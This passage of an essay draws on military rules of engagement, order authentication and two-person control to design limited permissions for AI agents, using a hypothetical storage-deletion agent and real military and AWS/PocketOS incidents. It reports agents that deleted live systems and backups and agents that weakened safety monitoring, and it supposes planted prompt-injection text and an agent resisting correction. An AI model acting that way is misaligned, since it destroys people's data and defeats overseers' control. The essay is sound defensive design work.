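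According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, AWS employees said the company treats AI tools as part of the person using them and gives them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, so neither did their agents.

The argument continued in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on internal Amazon documents that CNBC and the Financial Times had seen. The documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI had not caused it. It said its systems had let a user's error have a broader impact than it should have.

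The two sides disagree about whether to blame AI, but on either account the permissions were too broad. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have made the same change, but a person might have been less likely to delete a live environment to repair it. Companies give engineers broad access partly because they expect such restraint. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which adds the second approval that was missing.

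An agent should have its own credential, with only the permissions its task requires. The same applies to sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts and instructs. If the main agent shares a credential that permits deleting files, a sub-agent told only to read them can still delete them.

### How a holder can narrow a credential

In *Macaroons* (2014), Arnar Birgisson, Joe Gibbs Politz and colleagues proposed a credential, called a macaroon, that any holder can restrict before passing it on, without contacting the service that issued it. It relies on a keyed hash, a function that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the code.

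Suppose that the company's deletion tool issues a macaroon to the storage agent:

1. The tool chooses an identifier n and computes s₀ = H(k, n), where k is a key that only the tool knows.
2. The tool adds the restriction c₁, "test account only", and computes s₁ = H(s₀, c₁). It gives the agent n, c₁ and s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself.
3. The agent adds the restriction c₂, "list and inspect only", and computes s₂ = H(s₁, c₂). It gives a sub-agent n, c₁, c₂ and s₂, but not s₁.
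4. When the sub-agent makes a request, the tool starts from k and repeats the calculation. If the result matches s₂, the tool checks that the request satisfies both c₁ and c₂.

The sub-agent cannot remove c₂, because that requires s₁, which it cannot compute from s₂. It can add another restriction, but the tool requires every restriction to hold, so an addition can never permit anything new. A restriction that said "everything is allowed" would have no effect. The military principle that authority may be narrowed but not widened therefore also holds in software, where mathematics rather than discipline enforces it.

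Birgisson and colleagues also allow a restriction that only another service can lift. The holder must get proof from that service and send it with the request. A company could use this for retained rules. An approval service would issue the proof after the named manager agreed, and could limit the proof to one volume or one night.

Macaroons prevent an agent from widening the permissions it passes on but do not require it to narrow them, so an agent that holds s₁ could give it to the sub-agent unchanged. The ordinary program that starts sub-agents should therefore add the restrictions, so that they do not depend on the model's choices. A restriction reaches the tool only when somebody uses the credential, so a company that wants reports of every narrowing needs a separate log.

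### Proposals for delegating to agents

Recent proposals mostly build on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets an application act for a user without the user's password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South, Samuele Marro and colleagues, proposes adding a token that describes the agent and another that records what the user has authorised it to do. A service could then tell an agent's request from the user's own, which it cannot do if the agent uses the user's credential. The paper also proposes turning limits written in ordinary language into structured permissions that people can check.

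In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, considers existing standards adequate for simple cases within one organisation but sees harder problems when agents delegate to other agents across organisations. It recommends that authority shrink with each delegation. One way to do this is token exchange, an extension of OAuth in which the holder of a token asks a central server for a new one, and the server can refuse to issue one with broader authority. Unlike a macaroon, token exchange requires contact with the server at each step, but the server can record every delegation.

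The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, for a project to show how organisations could apply existing standards to agents. The centre asked the public, among other things, how to limit an agent's privileges when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. Somebody will still have to choose those limits, even if better tokens carry them.

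### The storage agent's two sub-agents

Suppose the storage agent divides its work between two sub-agents, a finder that searches for unused volumes and a remover that deletes them. The finder's credential lets it list and inspect storage in the test account, but not delete anything. When the finder identifies 14 volumes that seem to qualify, the program around the storage agent gives the remover a credential that permits only the deletion of those 14. The deletion tool still checks each request against the whole scope clause.

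Suppose someone has planted text in a volume's description telling agents to delete the customer archive. The finder may add the archive to its list, and the remover may try to delete it, but the tool will block the deletion because the archive is outside the test account. The finder can still do some damage by picking the wrong volumes, but only ones the scope clause allows.

If the storage agent starts a second remover to save time, each remover might have a limit of 20 deletions a night, no wider than the original permission, but together they could delete 40 volumes. The tool therefore has to count their deletions together. Macaroons make this fairly easy, because every copy keeps the identifier n of the original.

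The company adds this clause to the permission:

> The head of infrastructure approves this permission, and nobody else may widen it. The colleague responsible for records may narrow it but must tell the head of infrastructure. The agent may give sub-agents part of its authority, but they may not start further sub-agents. All deletions count towards the same limit of 20 a night. The agent may delete a test program's volumes before 120 days have passed only if the head of infrastructure approves this for a named program and night. A request for wider authority must state the reason and what will happen if the head of infrastructure refuses.

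The nightly limit, the "temporary" label and the other conditions still apply to early deletions. A program that creates thousands of volumes would need a separate request.

### When narrow permissions combine

Permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. Suppose the company has another agent that tidies labels in the test account. It cannot delete anything, and the storage agent cannot change labels. But if the labelling agent mistakenly marks old test results as "temporary", the storage agent may delete them, even though both agents have stayed within their authority. Checking that each credential is narrower than the one before it would not reveal the problem, because the harm comes from a sequence of actions by different agents.

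Armed forces deliberately combine units that have different permissions. Cole and colleagues include a sample table of what the ships of four countries may do, which helps planners choose which ships to send. Ships from Nation A may use disabling fire if higher authority permits it, but may not board. Ships from Nation D may board, even if the vessel's crew does not cooperate. If a planner sends one of each, the ship from Nation A can stop a vessel and the ship from Nation D can board it.

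A company looking for unwanted combinations of agents could start with the destructive permissions and ask who can change the facts they depend on. This is more practical than drawing up a similar table of all its agents, because 30 agents make 435 pairs and some harmful combinations involve three or more agents. For the storage agent, those facts include the label, the record of last use, whether a server is attached, and the protected list. The company could let only people apply the "temporary" label, or have the deletion tool ignore labels that another agent applied. It should also be careful about any agent that can detach disks from servers.

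## Conditions for acting, from declared enemies to self-defence

The storage agent's permission depends on a volume's label and the date of its last use. Conditions in rules of engagement can likewise concern what a target is, such as a submarine in an enemy's navy, or what it does, such as preparing to fire a torpedo. Identity and conduct require different evidence, and crews misjudge them in different ways.

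### Identity and conduct

Troops may attack a declared hostile force on the basis of its identity alone. Under the US standing rules that the Department of Defense released, such a force can be an army, a militia or a terrorist group. Before attacking an enemy submarine, a crew only has to establish that it belongs to the declared force, whether it is preparing to fire or heading home.

Without a declaration or some other authority for the mission, troops must wait for a hostile act or hostile intent. These include attacks, and threats of imminent attack, on US forces and on people and property that the United States has chosen to protect. Both terms also cover force that directly impedes a US mission. For example, a foreign crew that uses force to stop American sailors from recovering a lost nuclear weapon commits a hostile act even if it never shoots at anyone.

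"Imminent" is the difficult word, and according to the rules it "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". Troops at any level may decide whether an attack is imminent, based on everything they know at the time. A senior official who declares a force hostile usually has time to consult others, but a junior officer may have a minute to judge whether an approaching boat is about to attack.

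Cole and colleagues divide hostile intent into capability and intention. An unarmed fishing boat may lack the capability to attack even if its crew wants to. Possible signs of intention include aiming a weapon, coming within firing range and preparing to lay mines. No list of signs is conclusive, because a pilot on a routine patrol may also come within firing range. If there is time, a crew should test the other side's intentions by calling on the radio, changing course to see whether the other vessel follows, or firing warning shots.

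These tests can backfire. Cole and colleagues list pointing a radar at someone as a possible sign of hostile intent, but they also list using a fire control radar, which guides weapons, as a way to test someone's intent. Two nervous captains who test each other this way may both conclude that an attack is coming. Failing to respond to a test is another possible sign of hostile intent, but the crew may be listening to a different radio channel.

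Air defence rules often combine identity and conduct. According to the U.S. Army (2020), commanders may treat an aircraft as hostile if it begins an attack, appears to be in position for one, or does not send the right identification code. A missing code is weak evidence because the equipment that sends it can break. The aircraft's type may also fail to show which side it belongs to, since both sides may fly the same model.

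### How sure a crew must be

A commander can change how sure a whole force must be of its targets with a single setting, called the weapons control status. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) defines three statuses. Leaving aside self-defence, they work as follows:

| Status | Aircraft identified as hostile | Unidentified aircraft | Aircraft identified as friendly |
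|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire | May not fire |
| Weapons tight | May fire | May not fire | May not fire |
| Weapons hold | Only on a superior's order | Only on a superior's order | May not fire |

Weapons free and weapons tight differ only in how crews treat unidentified aircraft. Weapons tight is the normal status. Weapons free suits places where friendly aircraft have no reason to be. A commander may use it around important government sites while keeping the surrounding area at weapons tight or weapons hold.

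The status applies to a stated area and time. Commanders can set different statuses for different weapons, or for aircraft and ballistic missiles. Treating aircraft and missiles separately makes sense because crews can recognise a ballistic missile by its distinctive path more reliably than they can tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one.

Commanders announce the danger of attack separately. Condition white means that an air or missile attack is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or under way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise that a change of warning should not automatically trigger a particular action. A commander who expects an attack can therefore put more crews on alert without allowing them to shoot at unidentified aircraft. If a higher warning automatically loosened the rules for firing, crews would need less proof that an aircraft was hostile just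 as more friendly aircraft took off to meet the attack.

Crews may defend themselves under every status, even hold. However, the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) cautions that this permission may not extend to defending others, which depends on more detailed instructions.

A company with many agents could use a similar setting. At "tight", an agent would delete only what a program had confirmed to be unused. At "hold", it would delete nothing. If a fault made the records of last use unreliable, an engineer could switch every agent to hold at once instead of editing dozens of permissions. At "free", an agent could delete anything not known to be needed. That is reasonable only for temporary files that a program can easily recreate, so the storage agent should never run at free.

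### Eleven steps before an attack

A correctly identified enemy target may still be one that troops should not attack. In Cole and colleagues' model checklist, a planner goes through these steps:

1. Confirm that the ROE or orders authorise the attack.
2. Confirm that the target is not on a no-strike or restricted target list.
3. Confirm that the target contributes effectively to the enemy's military action.
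4. Confirm that destroying or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the current circumstances.
5. Ask whether the attack is likely to harm civilians or damage their property. If not, go to step 11.
6. Confirm that the ROE and the targeting directive permit such harm.
7. Look for another target that offers the same advantage with less risk to civilians. If there is one, start again with that target.
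8. Take all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods.
9. Warn civilians if circumstances permit.
10. Ask whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. If so, do not attack.
11. Attack, but keep watching, and reassess if circumstances change.

Suppose a planner approves an attack on a bridge that enemy convoys use, expecting no civilians nearby. While the aircraft is on its way, a bus full of refugees breaks down on the bridge. This changes the answer at step 5, so the planner has to work through steps 6 to 10 before the attack can continue.

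A program could handle the first two steps by looking up the target in the orders and lists. Most of the other steps require judgement. Steps 3 and 4 depend on what the enemy is trying to do, and step 10 requires the planner to weigh lives against a military advantage. An air defence crew with a missile apparently coming towards it has no time to go through these steps.

### A friendly aircraft that looked like a missile

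Patriot is a US air defence system that launches missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its computers classify what the radar detects and show the results as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains. The system also sends coded signals to identify aircraft, and friendly aircraft should reply automatically.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both airmen. The crew had about 60 seconds to decide what was approaching, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew requested identification, received no reply and fired.

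According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed a faulty transponder, the device on the Tornado that should have replied. It also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed its procedures and ROE. The computer had wrongly labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. An aircraft flying towards a radar may be going home, but an anti-radiation missile flying towards it is an attack, so the rules allowed the crew to shoot.

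The British inquiry was more critical of the rules. It found that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broader than the threat from Iraq required, and that the self-defence rules did too little to protect a misidentified friendly aircraft. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the surrounding airspace.

Another Patriot crew shot down a US Navy fighter in April, killing its pilot. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter attacked the radar in response.

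The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the performance of the Patriot missile system. According to SpaceNews, the board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The board also found that identification systems had worked poorly and that the military could not combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. The identification problem was already known, and the board was "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a proper fix (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

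Giving operators a larger role would not solve the problem by itself, because people often trust automated advice too much. But the crew would have had a better chance with narrower criteria, or with data from another radar that had tracked the Tornado since it left Iraq.

### An airliner that seemed to attack

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew of the *Vincennes* identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter, partly because a sailor reported that it was sending a military identification code. They broadcast several warnings and heard no reply. Sailors then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers ordered his crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on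 board.

The United States was not at war with Iran, so even a real Iranian F-14 would not have been a target just because it was Iranian. The rules did allow Rogers to fire at an aircraft that showed hostile intent, without waiting for it to shoot first. Captains in the Gulf had a strong reason to use that authority, because in May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the ship had not fired a shot.

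Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code. The radar system had worked, but some of the crew, stressed and expecting an attack, had misread its data. The military code probably came from another aircraft at the airfield. Fogarty still concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information his crew gave him.

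The airliner's silence also counted against it. Its pilots may not have been listening to the emergency channel, or may not have realised the warnings were for them. The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, followed the same aircraft on radar and decided it was not a threat.

The *Vincennes* crew also misidentified the aircraft, but the belief that it was attacking gave Rogers authority to fire. The radar correctly showed the airliner climbing, so a more accurate radar would not have helped. Somebody needed to check the spoken reports against the altitude on the display.

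### The limits of self-defence

US commanders have an obligation as well as a right to defend their units, so a captain may not accept a missile strike to avoid a diplomatic incident. The Department of Defense holds that international agreements cannot limit this right. US troops keep it when they serve under a foreign commander. If a multinational force's rules seem to conflict with it, US troops follow their own rules until their superiors resolve the matter.

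The standing rules also limit how troops defend themselves:

- **De-escalation:** When time and circumstances permit, troops should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw or stop.
- **Necessity:** Troops may use force only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent, and only while it continues.
- **Proportionality:** Troops may use more force than the attacker, but no more than they need to respond decisively.

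If men in a small boat fire rifles at a warship, the warship's crew may fire back with a heavier gun. The crew may also chase the boat if the men continue to attack or threaten them. If the men throw their rifles overboard and sail away, the crew's authority to fire ends.

Other countries treat self-defence differently. Cole and colleagues report that some consider defending a unit a right but not an obligation, some do not regulate self-defence through ROE at all, and some do not allow their troops to use force to protect another country's citizens. Ships from two allied navies may therefore have different authority to help each other in the same attack, and planners need to know this before the ships sail.

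Colonel Gary Corn, a US Army lawyer, argues in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (2016) that the US rules rest on a legal mistake. He traces them to Cold War guidance for naval forces, which drew on a country's right to defend itself against armed attack. The current rules apply the same framework to a platoon or a single soldier. As the US government widened its view of when a country may strike first, the authority of small units grew too. The term "inherent right", which also appears in the UN Charter, has led many soldiers to believe they have a personal right that no commander can restrict.

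Corn illustrates the confusion with the case of Michael Behenna, an American lieutenant in Iraq. Behenna took a detainee to a remote spot for an unauthorised interrogation, pointed a pistol at his head and threatened to kill him. Behenna shot him, and later testified that the detainee had thrown a piece of concrete and lunged for the gun. A court-martial convicted Behenna, and an appeals court found that he had lost the right to self-defence by unlawfully assaulting the detainee with deadly force. When Behenna's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case, 37 retired generals, admirals and other senior officers supported the request, objecting to judging a soldier in a combat zone by the rules for "a soldier's stateside barroom brawl".

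The disagreement is about where a soldier's right to use force comes from. The retired officers thought that soldiers doing something unauthorised should not automatically lose the right to defend themselves. Corn replies that soldiers on a military operation act for the state, so the law on force by public officials should govern them. He accepts that rules can be too strict and leave troops unable to protect themselves. But his account better explains why commanders can, and regularly do, order soldiers to hold fire at some risk to themselves.

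### Facts that a program can check

The storage agent's conditions resemble questions about identity because a program can check them without guessing what anyone is thinking. It can look up whether a volume is in the test account, carries the label "temporary" and has had no reads or writes for 120 days. It can also check whether a backup exists and a test has restored it successfully.

"Nobody needs this volume" is closer to a judgement of hostile intent. The agent would have to infer people's plans from signs such as an old date or a name like "test-2". Once it expects to find rubbish, it may read every sign that way, much as the *Vincennes* crew interpreted the airliner's movements as an attack. A language model can still make useful suggestions, and might recommend keeping a volume because it contains invoices. But if the program could not confirm a condition, the model's opinion that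 the volume is useless should never substitute for that confirmation.

Facts in a database can also be wrong or missing. The Patriot crew treated the lack of a reply as a sign of danger, but the Tornado hadn't replied because its equipment had failed. An empty access log could mean that nobody has read a volume, or that somebody turned off logging. The deletion tool therefore needs evidence that logging worked throughout the 120 days. Without that evidence, it should refuse the deletion, just as a crew at weapons tight does not fire at an unidentified aircraft.

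A model may have the right facts and still not act on them. The OpenAI agents that weakened safety monitoring had considered whether to preserve it, so a warning in the prompt may not be enough. The storage agent might read in its prompt that an account holds real customers' data, understand this, and still try to delete something there. The deletion tool should block the request whatever the agent believes.

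### When the facts change after the check

A condition can stop being true between the check and the deletion. Suppose the finder reports at 1:00 that a volume is not attached to any server. An engineer attaches it at 1:20, and at 1:40 the remover sends a request to delete it. Both sub-agents have followed their instructions, but the engineer loses the volume.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Checking again at 1:40 would have saved the engineer's disk. But some time would still pass between the tool's last check and the deletion, and somebody could attach the volume then.

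A conditional request can close the gap. Suppose the provider gives each volume a version number that increases whenever somebody changes the volume or attaches it to a server. The tool reads the number, 418, checks all the conditions, and asks the provider to delete the volume only if the number is still 418. If the engineer has attached the volume in the meantime, the number is 419 and the provider refuses. The provider has to compare the numbers and delete the volume in a single step, or somebody could still attach the volume between the two. Where a provider does not offer such requests, the tool should check as late as possible and use the recoverable delete command, so that the rare mistake can be undone.

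An engineer may plan to use a volume next Monday, and the tool cannot detect this from a version number, so the company can borrow the military practice of giving a warning. The tool could write to the volume's owner seven days before the deletion and cancel the deletion if the owner objects. Silence should not count as evidence that the volume is unused, since the owner may be on holiday. After the seven days, the tool must check every condition again.

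### Should an agent have emergency authority?

The storage agent can wait for morning, but a security agent may not be able to. If malicious software is encrypting one machine's files and spreading across the network, a ten-minute delay could let it reach hundreds more machines. Cutting off the infected machine would contain the damage, and an engineer could reconnect it later. A company that refuses to authorise this in advance is also taking a risk, like a navy that forbids its captains to fire until headquarters approves.

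However, isolating a machine can do serious harm if it runs a hospital's records system or a factory's safety controls. An attacker who knows that the agent isolates suspicious machines could fake the signs of an infection and make the agent shut down the company. The agent might also interpret "emergency" too broadly. If soldiers may call an attack imminent before it is immediate, an agent might call a nearly full disk an emergency and start deleting files. Ordinary security software can already isolate a machine when it detects specific signs of an attack, so the company may not need a language model's judgement for this.

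A narrow emergency authority is reasonable for a security agent if people cannot respond in time. The company should name the action, such as disconnecting a machine from the network, and exclude machines that are too important to disconnect without a person's approval. A separate detector should confirm the signs of infection, and the agent should alert an engineer immediately. The agent should not delete the infected files, because investigators may need them and the infection cannot spread from a disconnected machine. A limit of three machines an hour would contain the damage from a false alarm, although it would also slow the response to a real outbreak.

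The agent's own mistakes should not give it more authority. Suppose it makes an unauthorised change that brings down a server, then claims emergency authority to delete and rebuild it. The company should treat that claim much as the appeals court treated Behenna's. The agent should stop and call an engineer, unless the emergency rule would have allowed the same action no matter who caused the problem.

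No agent should have a right of self-defence. Soldiers need one because they can die. If someone stops an agent, the company may lose some work, but it can usually restart the agent. The military definition of a hostile act would be especially dangerous in a company because it includes force that impedes the mission. An engineer who revokes the storage agent's credential impedes its mission, and if the agent had a commander's right and obligation to defend itself, it would have grounds to resist the engineer's attempt to correct it.

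An intruder may switch off a security agent before stealing data. The company needs to prevent this, but it can do so without letting the agent defend itself. It can restrict who may stop the agent, alert an engineer whenever the agent stops, and have another system watch the network while the agent is off. These measures protect the agent as they would any other piece of equipment, and the company can still turn it off.

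### The storage agent's conditions clause

The company adds this clause to the permission:

> The deletion tool must check every condition itself immediately before each deletion and must refuse if it cannot confirm one. The volume must have a separately stored backup, made after its last change, that has passed a restore test. The tool must warn the volume's owner seven days before deleting it and cancel the deletion if the owner objects. The deletion must not go ahead if the volume changes or somebody attaches it to a server after the check. Any engineer may put all deletions on hold, but only the head of infrastructure may lift the hold. The agent has no emergency authority and may not act to protect itself, its credential or its task.

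The backup has to be stored separately because PocketOS lost access to its backups when the agent deleted the volume that held them. It also has to be made after the last change, or it will lack the latest files. Backups cost money, so the company will save less than if it only deleted the volumes. It could use cheaper, slower storage, since nobody has opened these files for months.

The backup and the seven-day warning would be pointless when the faulty program fills the test account with useless data in one night. The head of infrastructure can therefore waive both when approving early deletions for a named program. The other checks still apply, so the agent would not delete a volume that an engineer had attached to a server to find out what went wrong.

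## Checking that an order is genuine

The head of infrastructure can waive the backup and the seven-day warning, so anyone who can impersonate that person can too. Armed forces have a similar problem on the radio, where an enemy may transmit on their commanders' frequency. The recipient of an order needs to answer four questions before acting on it.

| Question | Military procedure |
|---|---|
| Did the order come from the person named as its sender? | Challenge and reply |
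| Did anybody alter it on the way? | Codes calculated from the message itself |
| May that sender give this order? | Rules on who may approve what, and codes that only the proper authority can release |
| Is the order lawful? | Legal review in advance, and the duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders |

An order can pass some of these tests and fail others. If a colonel permits artillery fire that a superior has banned, the order is genuine but the colonel has no authority to give it. A camp commander has authority over the guards but may not order them to kill prisoners.

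### Challenge and reply

In challenge and reply, both sides hold the same secret table of codes. One side reads out a challenge, such as two letters, and the other answers with the matching entry. An enemy who overhears the exchange learns only one pair, which is useless if the two sides never use it again.

The US President goes through a similar exchange before ordering a nuclear strike. According to IFLScience, a senior officer in the Pentagon's war room issues a challenge, and the President replies with the corresponding code from a card known as the biscuit. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the Kings Weapons* (2025) explains that the card only confirms the President's identity, although people often think that the President carries the launch codes.

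The right answer shows only that the caller has the card. Bill Clinton's codes were reportedly missing for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his card, and the FBI later recovered it from a bin. Software credentials have the same weakness. Railway's API accepted the PocketOS agent's deletion request because the token was valid, although nobody at PocketOS had asked for the deletion.

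### Forged and altered messages

A code that stops an enemy from inventing an order may not stop the enemy from changing a real one. Ross Anderson gives an example in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering. A commander and a subordinate agree to send each order as a three-digit number. Under their secret key, even numbers mean "attack Russia", odd numbers mean "attack China", and a genuine number leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337.

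An enemy who knows the scheme but not the key has about a 1 in 337 chance of guessing a valid number. But an enemy who intercepts 012, the order to attack Russia, can add 337 and send 349, which is also valid. Because 349 is odd, the subordinate attacks China.

The keyed hash used in macaroons avoids this problem if the sender calculates it from the whole message. Changing even one word then requires a new hash, which the enemy cannot calculate without the key. The enemy could still record a genuine order and resend it a week later, so forces also use serial numbers to detect outdated orders.

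### From the President to the launch crew

After the President gives the order, the Pentagon's command centre sends it to the launch crews as a short encrypted message. The crews take a sealed card from a locked safe and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, the crews can treat the order as authentic.

The message also contains codes that the crews need to launch. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes this arrangement for land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. A crew that merely believed it had permission would still lack the code. The equipment therefore helps to answer the question of authority, which US policy otherwise settles simply: only the President may order the use of nuclear weapons. (In the 1950s, Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use them if they could not reach him.)

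Control of nuclear weapons used to depend much more on people. In the early 1960s, American officials found a foreign pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with US nuclear weapons at an allied airfield, with one 18-year-old American sentry on guard. The sentry told them he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission. One of the officials told him to shoot the bomb instead. President Kennedy then ordered technical controls on the thousands of US weapons assigned to NATO.

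The United States arrived at a rule that Anderson summarises as "authorization, environment, intent". The President must authorise the weapon's use, the weapon must sense the right surroundings, and the officer in command must unambiguously order its use. A missile warhead, for example, must experience zero gravity before it arms, which cannot happen in a storage bunker. The storage agent's deletion tool can likewise require a valid permission, check the volume's condition and wait for an explicit request.

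### The two-person rule

Checking that an order is genuine does not prevent one person from making a mistake or acting without an order. At least two qualified people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a US nuclear weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) gives the aim as ensuring that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

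The U.S. Air Force's *AFI 91-104* requires each member of a two-person team to know the task's safety and security requirements and to be able to detect an error promptly. Leaving one person alone with an opportunity to tamper with a weapon is a violation, even if that person touches nothing. The Air Force allows exceptions in emergencies that immediately threaten people or the weapon's security, but does not count war exercises as emergencies.

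Shared control may have prevented a nuclear attack in October 1962. American ships were dropping practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to Anderson, all three senior officers on board had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

Extra checks don't help if nobody carries them out. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that four groups should have checked the missiles before take-off but did not follow the procedures. The Defense Science Board (2007) examined the causes of the incident.

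Anderson describes each failure. The missile schedule was out of date. The ground crew did not look through the glass portholes that would have shown whether the warheads were real. A driver called in the missiles' identification numbers, but nobody at the control centre checked them. The navigator inspected only the wing that carried no live warheads. After landing, the aircraft sat unguarded for nine hours.

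If five checks each fail one time in ten, all five will fail together only once in 100,000 times, provided that the failures are independent. At Minot each group could assume that another would catch any mistake, and the airmen had replaced the official procedures with an informal checklist.

### When to refuse an order

Lawyers answer much of the fourth question before anybody gives an order. They help plan US nuclear strikes, and they do a faster review of any new plan drawn up during a crisis. The same approach suits a company, where a lawyer can check once whether tax law or a court case requires it to keep certain files, rather than leaving the storage agent to work it out every night.

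Soldiers still have to judge the orders they receive. *Brief Overview of the Law of War* (Ney, 2020) states that US troops must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. The word "clearly" matters because a soldier may not know everything the commander knows. The defence website War on the Rocks discusses William Calley, an American lieutenant who killed civilians in Vietnam and said he had been following orders. A court held that the order was "palpably illegal", whatever Calley's intelligence. However, a soldier has no right to refuse to advance along the road a commander has chosen just because he thinks another would be safer.

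Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, contrast the US test with Germany's, which requires orders to respect human dignity and be useful for military service. A German soldier may therefore have grounds to refuse a degrading or pointless order even if it is not clearly criminal.

Doubts about a nuclear order would probably lead to questions first. The Congressional Research Service expects legal concerns to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told the Federation of American Scientists that officers who received an unexplained order should ask the President for more information. They would have time to ask if the President had started the conversation. They would have little time if enemy missiles were on their way, because the President might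 have less than ten minutes to decide. Refusal by a few missile officers might not prevent a launch, because two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch its missiles.

Grimal and Pollard argue that future AI systems should also be able to refuse military orders. Their proposed system would look for signs of human error, such as a commander acting out of revenge, and could reject even a lawful order. They compare it to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake, but acknowledge that a faulty one led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max fleet.

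Their proposal is too broad for a company's software agent, which has little basis for judging a manager's motives. But there is a good case for letting the storage agent decline a deletion, because the file stays where it is and an engineer can investigate. The agent should not be able to take over and do something else, as an anti-stall system does. It also should not be able to refuse an order to stop, because then a mistake could continue while the agent and the engineer disagreed.

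### A genuine request to attack the wrong building

On 3 October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The charity had sent the hospital's coordinates to US and NATO officials four days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, summarised the investigation's findings in a public statement that November.

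Afghan troops planned to clear a former intelligence headquarters that they believed insurgents were occupying. According to *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (Campbell, 2015), an American commander working with them had the correct coordinates sent to the aircraft. But the aircraft had moved about eight miles away because its crew thought someone had fired a missile at it. At that distance its sensors were less accurate and directed the crew to an empty field. The crew then picked the nearest large building, which roughly matched the description of the headquarters but was the MSF hospital.

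When the aircraft returned to its usual position, its equipment correctly matched the coordinates to the headquarters. The crew now had coordinates and a physical description that pointed to different buildings, but they kept relying on the description. They had seen no hostile activity at the hospital. They had no copy of the no-strike list on board, because they had taken off 69 minutes early for an emergency and skipped the usual briefing.

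The commander on the ground asked the crew to attack. The request was genuine and the original coordinates were right, so better radio codes would not have saved the hospital. But the investigation found that the commander lacked the authority to direct the attack in those circumstances. He couldn't see either building and relied mainly on information from the Afghan troops.

The attack could still have been stopped a minute before firing, when the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters as the target. The headquarters had access to the no-strike list, but nobody realised that the coordinates matched an entry on it. Staff there also believed that the troops needed immediate protection. A program could have compared the coordinates with the list in a fraction of a second, and one of the failures Campbell listed was the lack of a single system for making such checks.

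The attack began at 2:08 a.m., and the charity called a US officer at 2:20. Campbell says the aircraft had already stopped firing when commanders realised their mistake at 2:37, but U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* says the ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38. The investigation counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured. Doctors Without Borders (2016) reported 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

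The military disciplined or retrained 16 people but did not classify the attack as a war crime, because they had not known the building was a hospital. It also began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off (U.S. Central Command, *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center*, 2016).

The storage agent's deletion tool already checks the protected list, but it should also require two descriptions of each target, such as the volume's identifier and its name. If the descriptions refer to different volumes, the tool should reject the request instead of picking the more plausible volume.

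### Orders and data in the same text

A soldier does not treat a letter found on an enemy officer as an order, even if it tells the reader to withdraw. A language model can mistake text it finds for an order, because it receives its owner's instructions, file contents and tool results as one long sequence of text. The surrounding program marks where each part came from, and training teaches the model to respect those marks, but nothing guarantees that it will.

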